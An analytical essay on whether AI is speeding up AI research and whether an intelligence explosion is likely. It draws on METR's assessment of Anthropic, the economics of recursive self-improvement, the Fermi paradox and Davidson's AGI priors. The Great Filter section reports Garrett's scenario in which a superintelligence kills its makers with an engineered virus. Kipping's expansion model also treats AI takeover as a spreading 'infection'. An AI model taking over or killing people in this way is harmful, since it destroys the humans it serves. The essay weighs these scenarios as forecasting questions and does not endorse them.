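This is the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has serious weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

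The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in ability with no lasting change in pace. The later internal models make that reading harder to defend. He also recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

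Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed that method, so faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration. METR's 80% is still a guess by people who saw evidence that others cannot check.

### Why staff surveys give larger numbers

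Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

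Even an accurate figure for each person would not apply to the whole company. In July, METR (2026) asked what it would mean if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they had spent half their time coding before AI, a simple formula gives the overall gain in productivity:

M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers used to spend on it. The result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It could fall further, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job, and people ask it for programs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write.

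People also seem to overestimate gains in speed relative to gains in value. In a METR (2026) survey, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double only if everyone effectively worked about five times faster. If that is right, METR's estimate that AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times faster implies that the staff work less than five times faster, well below the 12 times they reported. The self-reports therefore look inflated, but they are compatible with a real and growing effect.

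Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish largely accepts METR's findings. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much. He reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

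A company that works twice as fast has not necessarily started an intelligence explosion, because one measured doubling doesn't establish whether more will follow. If its pace stayed at twice the old rate, it would need 50 years to make the progress that would once have taken a century. If its pace doubled again every year, it would need just over five years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, works out when a speed-up would feed itself. There are two feedback loops. One is the effect that existing algorithms have on the search for better ones, which may be harmful if the easy ideas have gone. The other runs through AI itself, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Growth accelerates with no increase in staff or computing power if

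a + (b × c) > 1

- a is the percentage change in the rate of finding improvements when algorithms become 1% more efficient and AI's capability stays the same.
- b is the percentage change in that rate when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage change in AI's capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

If a is 0.3, b is 0.6 and c is 0.8, for example, a + bc is 0.78, and progress slows unless people add more resources. This can happen even if AI does all the research, so full automation isn't enough for the explosion that Good expected.

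Because the factors are multiplied, one low factor can also undermine the second loop. An AI might become much better at the narrow tasks companies use to measure AI research but hardly better at anything else. The loop could then run quickly for a while without producing a superintelligence, which has to excel at nearly all intellectual work.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep up its pace without more staff or computers if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, ten points of progress would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the required 4 times. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening.

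The 9% relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity. If they overstate it, as the surveys suggest, the loop is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues published in September, before METR reported on the newer internal models.

Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply a factor of only about 1.7. Both calculations are rough, but the difference matters because a few model releases could make the loop 1.7 times stronger, while an explosion that requires a tenfold increase may need a new discovery.

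Naam's other evidence is that AI still completes only short pieces of research without help. That rules out full automation for now, but AI can still speed up research by assisting people, even if it completes none of it alone. Naam also saw no clear acceleration in September, but METR's findings now cast doubt on that.

Patel thinks the remaining obstacles could disappear suddenly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from making mistakes in simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Experiments on small models also give results that can be checked, but the largest experiments take months and are expensive, so an AI can't practise on thousands of them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, find that each unit of progress has been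 getting more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### Weak programs and weak loops

The compiler stopped improving for a reason that applies to any self-improver, however intelligent. It had access to its own design and unlimited time, but neither helped after the first pass, because that pass only made it faster and further gains didn't depend on speed. An AI that can edit its own code won't improve explosively unless it also gets better at finding edits, by enough to make up for the easy ones it has already used.

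EURISKO stalled for a much less general reason. Nearly all the changes it could try were useless, and it had little understanding of which ones were worth trying. A language model trained on enormous amounts of code can often propose a sensible change at the first attempt. This removes the cause that Lenat identified, though it doesn't guarantee that the model's improvements will continue. Most of the failures in the half-century that Hall reviewed came from programs with the same handicap as EURISKO, so even together they are weak evidence about today's systems.

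The Darwin Gödel Machine had a better start but couldn't change its model. If a longer run leveled off, that could mean self-improvement always fades, or only that tools and working methods can improve a given model's performance by a limited amount. Letting the agents retrain the model as well could help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues leave that for future work because of the cost.

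AI companies do retrain their models, but they have had few rounds in which AI did much of the work. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Even one round a month would give only twelve a year, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine had 80 in two weeks. Claim (2), that the candidate has had practically unlimited time, is false of these companies, so their lack of a superintelligence is weak evidence against compounding. The evidence would be stronger if their models kept improving and took over more of the research while progress stayed at about twice its old rate.

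## Why no superintelligence has arrived from elsewhere in the universe

AI companies have had only a few years in which AI could help them improve AI, but alien civilisations could have had billions. Slow growth therefore doesn't explain well why no alien superintelligence has arrived, because even improvements that never compounded could add up to a great deal in that time. In a universe with no beginning, some civilisations would have had unlimited time.

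### A universe with no beginning

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening in any million years. The chance that it has happened since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, is about 1 in 72 million. If the past is infinite and the chance has always been the same, or at least has not shrunk too fast, the event is certain to have happened already. But an event whose chance is 1/4 in the first age and halves in each later one has a better than even chance of never happening, even over infinitely many ages.

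In the steady-state theory, which Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed in 1948, the chance does stay the same. The universe has always been expanding, and new matter appears and forms new galaxies fast enough to keep the average density constant. There is no oldest galaxy. Ćirković (2005), in *The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past*, calculates that almost 2% of galaxies would be more than twice as old as the Milky Way. By the same formula, about one in 22,000 would be more than 60 billion years old.

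The physicist Paul Davies pointed out the difficulty in 1978, in a short comment on a different model in which the universe is infinitely old and life is concentrated in our part of it. He asked why that part did not contain "technological communities of unlimited age". In 1982, Frank Tipler extended the argument to every universe that stays the same on the largest scale, including the steady-state one:

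1. Intelligent species have arisen at a constant rate forever.
2. Infinitely many of them arose early enough, and close enough, to have reached the Earth by now.
3. Only one of them needs to have come.

The Earth should therefore already belong to a very old civilisation. Ćirković stresses that this conclusion would hold even if 99.99% of species stayed at home. Tipler also argued that atoms drifting in space must at some point have formed a self-reproducing machine by chance. Ćirković finds this version harder to assess because nobody can say what such a machine would do. For example, it might hunt down other self-reproducing machines.

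People noticed the basic problem long ago. The Roman poet Lucretius asked why, if the earth and sky had always existed, no poets had sung of events before the Theban and Trojan wars, and he concluded that the world was young. In 1945, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane made very nearly the "why not already" argument about the universe as a whole, asking of an eternal universe, "why has it not got better in the course of eternity?"

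Davies and Tipler concluded that the past is not infinite. An infinite past would still be possible if every civilisation stopped developing before it could spread between the stars. Ćirković replies that there could be no exceptions, since in an infinite past even the rarest would have happened. Human spacecraft have already entered interstellar space, so the limit would also have to be only slightly above our own level. Separate evidence for a finite past came in 1965, when astronomers reported faint radiation left over from a hot early universe, which the steady-state theory could not easily explain. The absence of ancient civilisations therefore counts against infinite time. It is not evidence about whether self-improvement compounds, because claim (2), that the candidate has had unlimited time, is literally false for every candidate.

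The argument can also fail for an infinite past if nothing could happen during most of it. In the Eddington–Lemaître model, popular around 1930, matter stayed perfectly uniform for an infinite time and then began to expand, so stars and civilisations have had only a finite time to develop. The argument could also fail in a universe that repeatedly collapses and expands, if each collapse destroys all trace of earlier civilisations.

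In some modern theories of inflation, the very rapid expansion that may have preceded the hot early universe, new "bubble universes" keep forming in a larger whole that may have no beginning. Past time could then be infinite after all. Ćirković describes two main ways to explain why no superintelligence has reached us. The larger whole may have had a beginning, or no signal or traveller may be able to pass between bubbles. In the second case, superintelligences could exist in infinitely many bubbles and we would never know.

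### Crossing the galaxy

The past is finite but very long. The astronomer Vladimir Lipunov, whom Ćirković quotes, assumed that a technological civilisation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 100 years. Over 10 billion years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^43,000,000. Lipunov considered the lack of visible "space miracles" a serious puzzle. But no civilisation could grow that much, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. At his rate, growth would reach a factor of 10^80 in about 18,400 years. A civilisation a billion years old should therefore have reached its limits long ago, whatever they are.

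The astronomer Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, asked how long it would take such a civilisation to get here, and concluded that extraterrestrials don't exist. People often call this argument Fermi's paradox, but Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi only asked where everybody was.

Hart started from what he called "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He imagined people sending ships to the 100 nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with each colony then sending out its own ships. With nuclear fusion, a ship would have to carry about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and slow down. Without pauses between voyages, the colonies would cover most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time.

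Tipler replaced the colonists with self-reproducing machines. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he expects computers with human-level intelligence within about a century. A spacecraft carrying one of these computers and the means to copy itself could travel to another star, build more spacecraft from asteroids and send them onwards. The civilisation that launched the first machine would pay for only that one. If each machine makes two copies, the 37th generation has more than 100 billion members, roughly one for each star in the galaxy.

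| Speed | Time to travel 100,000 light years | Share of the galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|
| Present rockets | 950 million years | 9.5% |
| 1% of the speed of light | 10 million years | 0.1% |
| 10% of the speed of light | 1 million years | 0.01% |

The first row uses Tipler's figure of 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. He says that machines this slow would reach every star within 100 million years. That estimate looks too short, but even 950 million years is less than a tenth of the galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years.

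These machines would not have to be superintelligent. A superintelligence could presumably build them easily, so their absence is evidence that the galaxy does not contain an ancient superintelligence that wanted to spread.

Many replies to Hart concern the motives of aliens, who might prefer contemplation to travel, or might keep the Earth as a nature reserve (the zoo hypothesis). Hart answers that such an explanation has to apply to every civilisation at every time. The inhabitants of one planet might have had no interest in space in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later could have felt differently, and so could the inhabitants of any other planet.

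Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that civilisations might avoid building self-reproducing machines because they are dangerous, or might build other machines to destroy them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reports that in later simulations, such predators did not reduce the number of machines by much. Geoffrey Landis suggested in 1998 that colonies have a limited range and that some never send out ships, which could leave large gaps in the settled part of the galaxy. As with Turing's subcritical minds, the expansion dies out if each colony founds fewer than one new colony on average. But Hart's answer applies here too, because one civilisation with a higher average could fill the gaps.

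### A million galaxies

If machines can cross a galaxy so quickly, some could travel on to other galaxies. Kipping works out how rare such an expansion must be for most of the universe to have escaped it. He calls any takeover that spreads by itself an "infection", and assumes that an infected galaxy no longer produces observers like us. The share of the universe that is infected is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

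X is the average number of infections that would have reached a given galaxy by now. Half the universe is infected when X is 0.69, and a tenfold increase in X, to 6.9, raises the share to 99.9%.

Suppose infections can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and each spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Half the universe would then be infected today even if only about one galaxy in a million, or one star in 100 quadrillion (10^17), had ever started an infection. This is because an infection spreads 930 million light years in every direction in the remaining 9.3 billion years, and a sphere of that size contains roughly a million galaxies at Kipping's density, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Near the speed of light, the sphere has a thousand times the volume, so one galaxy in a billion is enough.

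If these figures are right, they make Hart's argument much stronger. If only one galaxy in a hundred produced an expanding civilisation, that could explain why none arose in the Milky Way, but civilisations from other galaxies would have reached us by now. The figures assume that machines can still work after travelling between galaxies for millions of years, which nobody has shown.

### Intelligence may be rare

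Perhaps hardly any planet produces a technological civilisation. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life on Earth appeared suspiciously late. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for only another billion. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would probably have appeared here much earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it near the end of their habitable period.

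In his model, evolution has to pass n "hard steps", each of which takes on average much longer than the planet's habitable lifetime, T. On the planets that pass all of them in time, the average time left afterwards is T/(n + 1). If T is 5.5 billion years and a billion years are left, n is 4 or 5. The chance that a planet passes all n steps is approximately

(T/τ)^n / n!

where τ is the average time that each step takes. If there are five steps and each takes on average 100 times as long as the planet has, the chance is 1 in 1.2 trillion. With one suitable planet for each of 100 billion stars, about one galaxy in twelve would ever produce a civilisation. This could explain why we see nobody in the Milky Way, but it is far too many for Kipping's universe if all these civilisations expand. With seven such steps, it would be about one galaxy in 5 million.

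Biologists dispute whether the steps were hard. Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in 2025 that a step can look unique because the first lineage to succeed drove out later ones, or because the others went extinct. They also suggested that humans appeared when they did because the Earth had only recently become suitable for them, for example by gaining enough oxygen in its air. If so, Carter's calculation from the time left on Earth doesn't work, although life could still be rare for other reasons.

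Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, find that an empty galaxy should not surprise us even if we have no particular reason to think life is rare. Researchers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of planets with life. They tend to put in one best guess for each factor, although some are extremely uncertain.

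A toy example in the paper shows how uncertainty about the factors affects the chance that a galaxy is empty. The chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the chance for each star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is around 10^-44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a few draws give thousands and offset the many that give almost none.

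Using realistic ranges instead of the toy ones, Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 53% to 99.6% probability that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 39% to 85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Much of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, which might be common or might require an extremely unlikely accident. Choosing different ranges would change these figures but not the mathematical point.

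If there have been no other civilisations, the fact that no superintelligence has arrived is not evidence against an intelligence explosion. The "why not already" argument applies only if some candidate had time to become superintelligent and failed to, and without other civilisations there would have been no candidates elsewhere.

### Observers in the places that nobody has reached

The observer selection effect that weakens the evidence from evolution could also make a crowded universe look empty to us. If alien machines had taken over 990 of 1,000 galaxies and prevented new civilisations from evolving there, all new civilisations would arise in the other ten galaxies and find that nobody had arrived. They would find the same if no galaxy had been taken over. The fact that nobody has arrived here therefore can't distinguish the two cases by itself.

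Kipping accepts this point. His limit of one galaxy in a million therefore depends on the disputed question of whether our existence is evidence for theories with more observers. If it isn't, we can infer almost nothing about how many galaxies are infected from our presence in an uninfected one. If it is, we should favour a middling number of infections. In Kipping's model, a universe with very few infections has few civilisations, and one with many has little room for new ones. The number of observers is greatest when the universe is 63% infected, assuming that civilisations and infections become more common together.

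In 2021, Robin Hanson and three co-authors used the same selection effect to explain why we exist so early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, and if intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce it. Most civilisations would otherwise appear far in the future, but Hanson and his co-authors suggest that expanding civilisations will soon take all the space, so any civilisation that evolves independently has to do so before then.

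"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that rapidly expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The estimate assumes that intelligent life evolves only after several very unlikely steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute. It also assumes that planets around small stars are good places for life. If they are not, humanity may not have appeared unusually early, and the paper's argument depends on that earliness.

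We might see an alien civilisation before it reaches us, and the slower it travels, the more warning we would have. Suppose one starts expanding a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At a tenth of the speed of light, it takes 10 billion years to arrive, and its first light reaches us 9 billion years earlier. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning is only about 10 million years. Most observers would therefore see slow expanders coming but not fast ones, provided that the expanders change the appearance of their galaxies. The absence of such changes in the sky is decent evidence against slow expanders, but much weaker evidence against a superintelligence, which could probably travel close to the speed of light.

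### AI as the reason for the silence

Hanson introduced the name "Great Filter" in 1998 for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. It could be an early step, such as the origin of life, or something that still lies ahead of us. His essay *The Great Filter* argues that signs of alien life would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get as far as we have, the more likely it is that something stops civilisations later.

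In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes that AI stops civilisations from spreading through space. He argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so every civilisation faces AI's dangers while still living on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett suggests that technological civilisations therefore last only 100 to 200 years.

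He puts this into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the other factors, a new civilisation appears about once every 100 years, so the number that exist at any time is

N = 0.01 × L

where L is the average lifetime in years. If L is 100 to 200, N is 1 or 2, and it is no surprise that radio searches have found nothing.

The formula also implies that a civilisation's chance of surviving its AI is extremely low, which Garrett does not discuss. At one civilisation every 100 years, 50 million would have appeared in the past 5 billion years. If one in a million survived, there would have been 50 survivors, and any of them could have filled the galaxy. For there probably to have been no survivors, the chance of survival must be well below 1 in 50 million. Kipping told Universe Today that he finds it hard to imagine a future filter that strong, since some civilisations would surely be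 wiser than ours. With less optimistic values, fewer civilisations would have faced the danger, but we would also need AI less to explain the silence.

A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist afterwards. Garrett says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to exploring space and could spread throughout the galaxy. His explanation therefore works for wars that destroy both people and machines, but a successful AI takeover would make the silence harder to explain. He allows that the disaster might destroy both, but does not explain why a superintelligence would so reliably fail to survive. If a war destroyed a civilisation before any superintelligence existed, claim (2) would be false, because the civilisation would have run out of time.

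Machines that have already left would also survive a disaster at home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a filter is irrelevant to the puzzle if it comes after a civilisation develops self-reproducing probes.

Dougan (2026) suggests in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* that a species may die out through falling birth rates, and that its machines then stop working because they never become conscious and remain tools. But von Neumann's self-reproducing machine copies its description without understanding it, and bacteria have spread across the Earth without any obvious consciousness. To outlast its makers, a machine needs the ability to repair and copy itself, and a program that makes it do so. Nobody has shown that it also needs to be conscious.

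### A superintelligence that nobody notices

The remaining possibility is that claim (5) is false and people would not notice a superintelligence. Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that civilisations hand their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI sees little point in conquering the galaxy if the main motives are prestige and romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) replies that a rational AI would still want to spread a little, to learn about other stars and to keep copies of its knowledge in case of disaster.

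A civilisation would need little energy to send small probes to nearby stars. Ivliev imagines a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A square kilometre of solar panels in space could collect that much within a day at 50% efficiency. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more, there would be millions of probes within a few million years.

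Ivliev concludes that no civilisation old and stable enough to do this has existed within reach of us, since we have found none of its probes. But he expects the probes to be small, quiet and hard to detect. Nobody has searched the solar system for 10-kilogram objects, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there are none. His argument is more convincing against the existence of civilisations that rebuild whole planetary systems, because we would be more likely to notice them.

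The aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through the hot season, is that superintelligences exist but are waiting for the universe to cool as it expands. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that an old civilisation might already have explored much of the universe and now care mainly about how much computing it can do in total. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, is lower in colder surroundings. The three calculated that a civilisation that saved its energy for the far future could do about 10^30 times as much computing with it as it could today.

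Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. The calculation they were answering assumes that a computer must release its waste heat into the background of space. But the universe today contains plenty of matter that is far from maximum disorder, and a computer can transfer its own disorder to that matter instead. Erasing one bit then uses up one bit of the matter's remaining order, however warm the background is. The background temperature therefore gives a civilisation no reason to be inactive now.

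Even if waiting were worthwhile, a dormant civilisation would have to protect its supplies. Stars burn fuel that it would want to keep, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Sandberg and his co-authors accepted that such a civilisation would try to prevent waste on this scale. They proposed looking for large natural processes that something seems to be holding back, but the stars we can see are still burning freely.

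## How much the absence so far should change a forecast

The absence of a superintelligence doesn't refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it could still make one less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × L

The likelihood ratio, L, is the chance of seeing no superintelligence by now if self-improvement can explode, divided by the chance of seeing none if it cannot. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that it can explode has odds of 1 to 1. Those odds become 0.9 to 1, or 47%, if L is 0.9, and 0.1 to 1, or 9%, if L is 0.1.

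| Belief in a possible explosion beforehand | After L = 0.9 | After L = 0.5 | After L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

If self-improvement cannot explode, hardly anyone would expect a superintelligence on Earth by now, so the bottom of the fraction is close to 1. The top is 1 minus the chance that at least one candidate was above any threshold for exploding, had enough time and resources to do so, and produced a result that people would have noticed. If that chance is 10%, L is about 0.9. To get an L of 0.1, a sceptic would have to put that chance at 90%.

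Adding candidates lowers L only if they could have failed for separate reasons. With ten independent candidates that each had a 5% chance of exploding, L would be 0.95^10, or about 0.6. But physics, chemistry and medicine all depend on human brains. If brains held back one of these fields, they probably held back the others too, so L stays near 0.95.

Alien civilisations are a special case because the bottom of the fraction may be well below 1. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody was ever close enough to reach us. Suppose also that, if somebody was, a civilisation that improved explosively would certainly have arrived, and one that improved steadily would have arrived with 90% probability, given billions of years. L is then 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94. The empty sky is evidence that nobody was close enough, but it hardly distinguishes explosive from steady improvement. Observer selection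 may weaken this evidence further.

### The versions that lose most

"Self-improvement can explode" covers several different beliefs, and the absence of superintelligence so far counts against some of them much more than others. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that no explosion is possible, 25% on a broad version in which any clever group should produce one within a few centuries, and 25% on a narrow version in which only a mind that can copy and redesign itself would. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no superintelligence by now is 10% if the broad version is true and 98% if the narrow one is.

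| Belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No explosion | 50% | 65% |
| Broad version | 25% | 3% |
| Narrow version | 25% | 32% |

The absence so far lowers the total probability of an explosion from 50% to 35%. The drop comes from the broad version. The narrow version, which most defenders hold about AI, becomes slightly more likely.

A defender can't avoid the loss by moving all their probability to the narrow version after looking at the record. The 25% has to be what they would have given the narrow version without knowing how history went, which is hard to estimate honestly. Good is less open to this charge because he limited his claim to machines better than every human back in 1965, before most of the failures in software, though he already knew that human history contained no superintelligence.

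### Seventy failed years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that no one had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

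If each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But when the field was founded, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance for the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) suggests a correction for using the rule over stretches of time.

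Davidson's own remedy was to choose the chance at the first trial, p, from experience with other ambitious projects. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1/(1/p + n)

With p = 1/300 and the 70 years since 1956, this is 1/370, so the yearly chance has fallen from 0.33% to 0.27%. The table applies the rule to other starting points.

| Chance in the first year (p) | Chance in the first ten years | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
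|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should sharply lower the odds of AGI soon for someone who expected quick success, but hardly change them for someone who expected a long wait. Anyone who now puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 1% must either have thought in 1956 that it would probably take many centuries, or know something beyond the fact that it hasn't happened. Davidson reached the same conclusion, finding that in his framework the record of failure alone could not push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%.

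Another setting in the rule controls how firmly to hold the first guess. Davidson usually set it at one "virtual success", as if the forecaster had seen one success before the trials began. With half a virtual success, each failure counts double. If p is 1/300, the yearly chance after 70 years is then 1/440, or 0.23%, only slightly lower than with one virtual success.

His framework can also produce a likelihood ratio. He considered a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. With p = 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise that probability to only 23%. With p = 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because a task that easy should have been finished long ago. The corresponding values of L for "AGI is possible" are about 0.82 and 0.12, so even here, how much the absence should change a forecast depends mostly on how soon the forecaster expected success.

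### Davidson's results and their critics

Davidson based p = 1/300 on four comparisons, all of which he considered fairly weak. He put the most trust in the comparison with technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also looked at technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, inventions that had transformed society, and famous mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which is solved each year. He thought p could reasonably be anywhere from 1/1000 to 1/100.

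In 2021, these were his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| A 1% rise in all research done so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the computing power of the largest training run | 2% | 13% | 22% |

He combined them and got 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He added that the 8% should drop to 4.6% if there was no AGI by the end of 2025. No system met his definition by then.

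But 4.6% would be a strange forecast to make now, and he didn't intend the method to be used that way. He deliberately left out what AI systems can do. On the calendar-year version with p = 1/300, AGI was more likely to arrive in the year after 1986 than it is in the coming year, because 40 fewer years had passed without it. The figure is a starting point that a forecaster has to adjust for everything learned since 1956 about how AI works.

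Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the results depend heavily on p, which comes from a subjective choice of comparisons. A reader who commented on it at LessWrong went further, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all later trials, and called the method "useless". That seems too harsh. Nothing that happened in 1956 resembled a random trial, but anyone who thinks AGI is unlikely soon because people have tried for so long is already using some rule for learning from failure. Davidson's method at least makes it possible to check whether the rule is reasonable.

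A more specific objection is that the yearly chance of success can't have been constant, since nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1957. Davidson tested this with a version of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. This makes success in the early years almost impossible, so failure in those years is weaker evidence. When he held the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed, requiring two achievements raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. But he assumed that we have no idea how many achievements remain. A forecaster who knew that many did would give a lower estimate.

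### A long history and a short one

The number of years that have passed is a poor measure of how much effort people have made. If effort doubles at a steady pace, successive doubling periods contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of work, so the most recent period always contains about half of all the work done so far.

How short that period is depends on what one counts. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, or growth of 9% a year. Tadepalli estimates that the research staff of the leading AI companies has been growing much faster, by a factor of nearly 2.4 a year. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

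| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 9% | 8 years |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 140% | 9.5 months |
| Computing power for the largest models | 300–400% | 5–6 months |

The faster rates can't have held ever since 1956, but the conclusion doesn't require that. Most of the computing ever used to train AI was used in the past year or two, so large attempts have been made for only a small part of the seventy years of AI research.

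The same correction applies to the ten thousand years of civilisation. Very little changed in most of those years, so Davidson weighted each year by population size, economic growth or technological progress, with the average year since 1956 counting as one trial. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amount to 168, 220 or 139 trials respectively. With p = 1/300, counting them lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to around 3%. Counting each year equally would lower it to about 0.2%.

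Rapid growth in effort creates more chances of success, but it also produces failures faster. If every year of one researcher's work is a trial, the next doubling of total effort will contain as many trials as the whole past. When past failures far outnumber 1/p, the rule then gives a 50% chance of success during that doubling, however long the record of failure. Davidson rejected this way of counting because it ignores ideas becoming harder to find. He preferred to count each 1% rise in total effort as a trial, so that a doubling always contains about 70 trials, however much work it takes.

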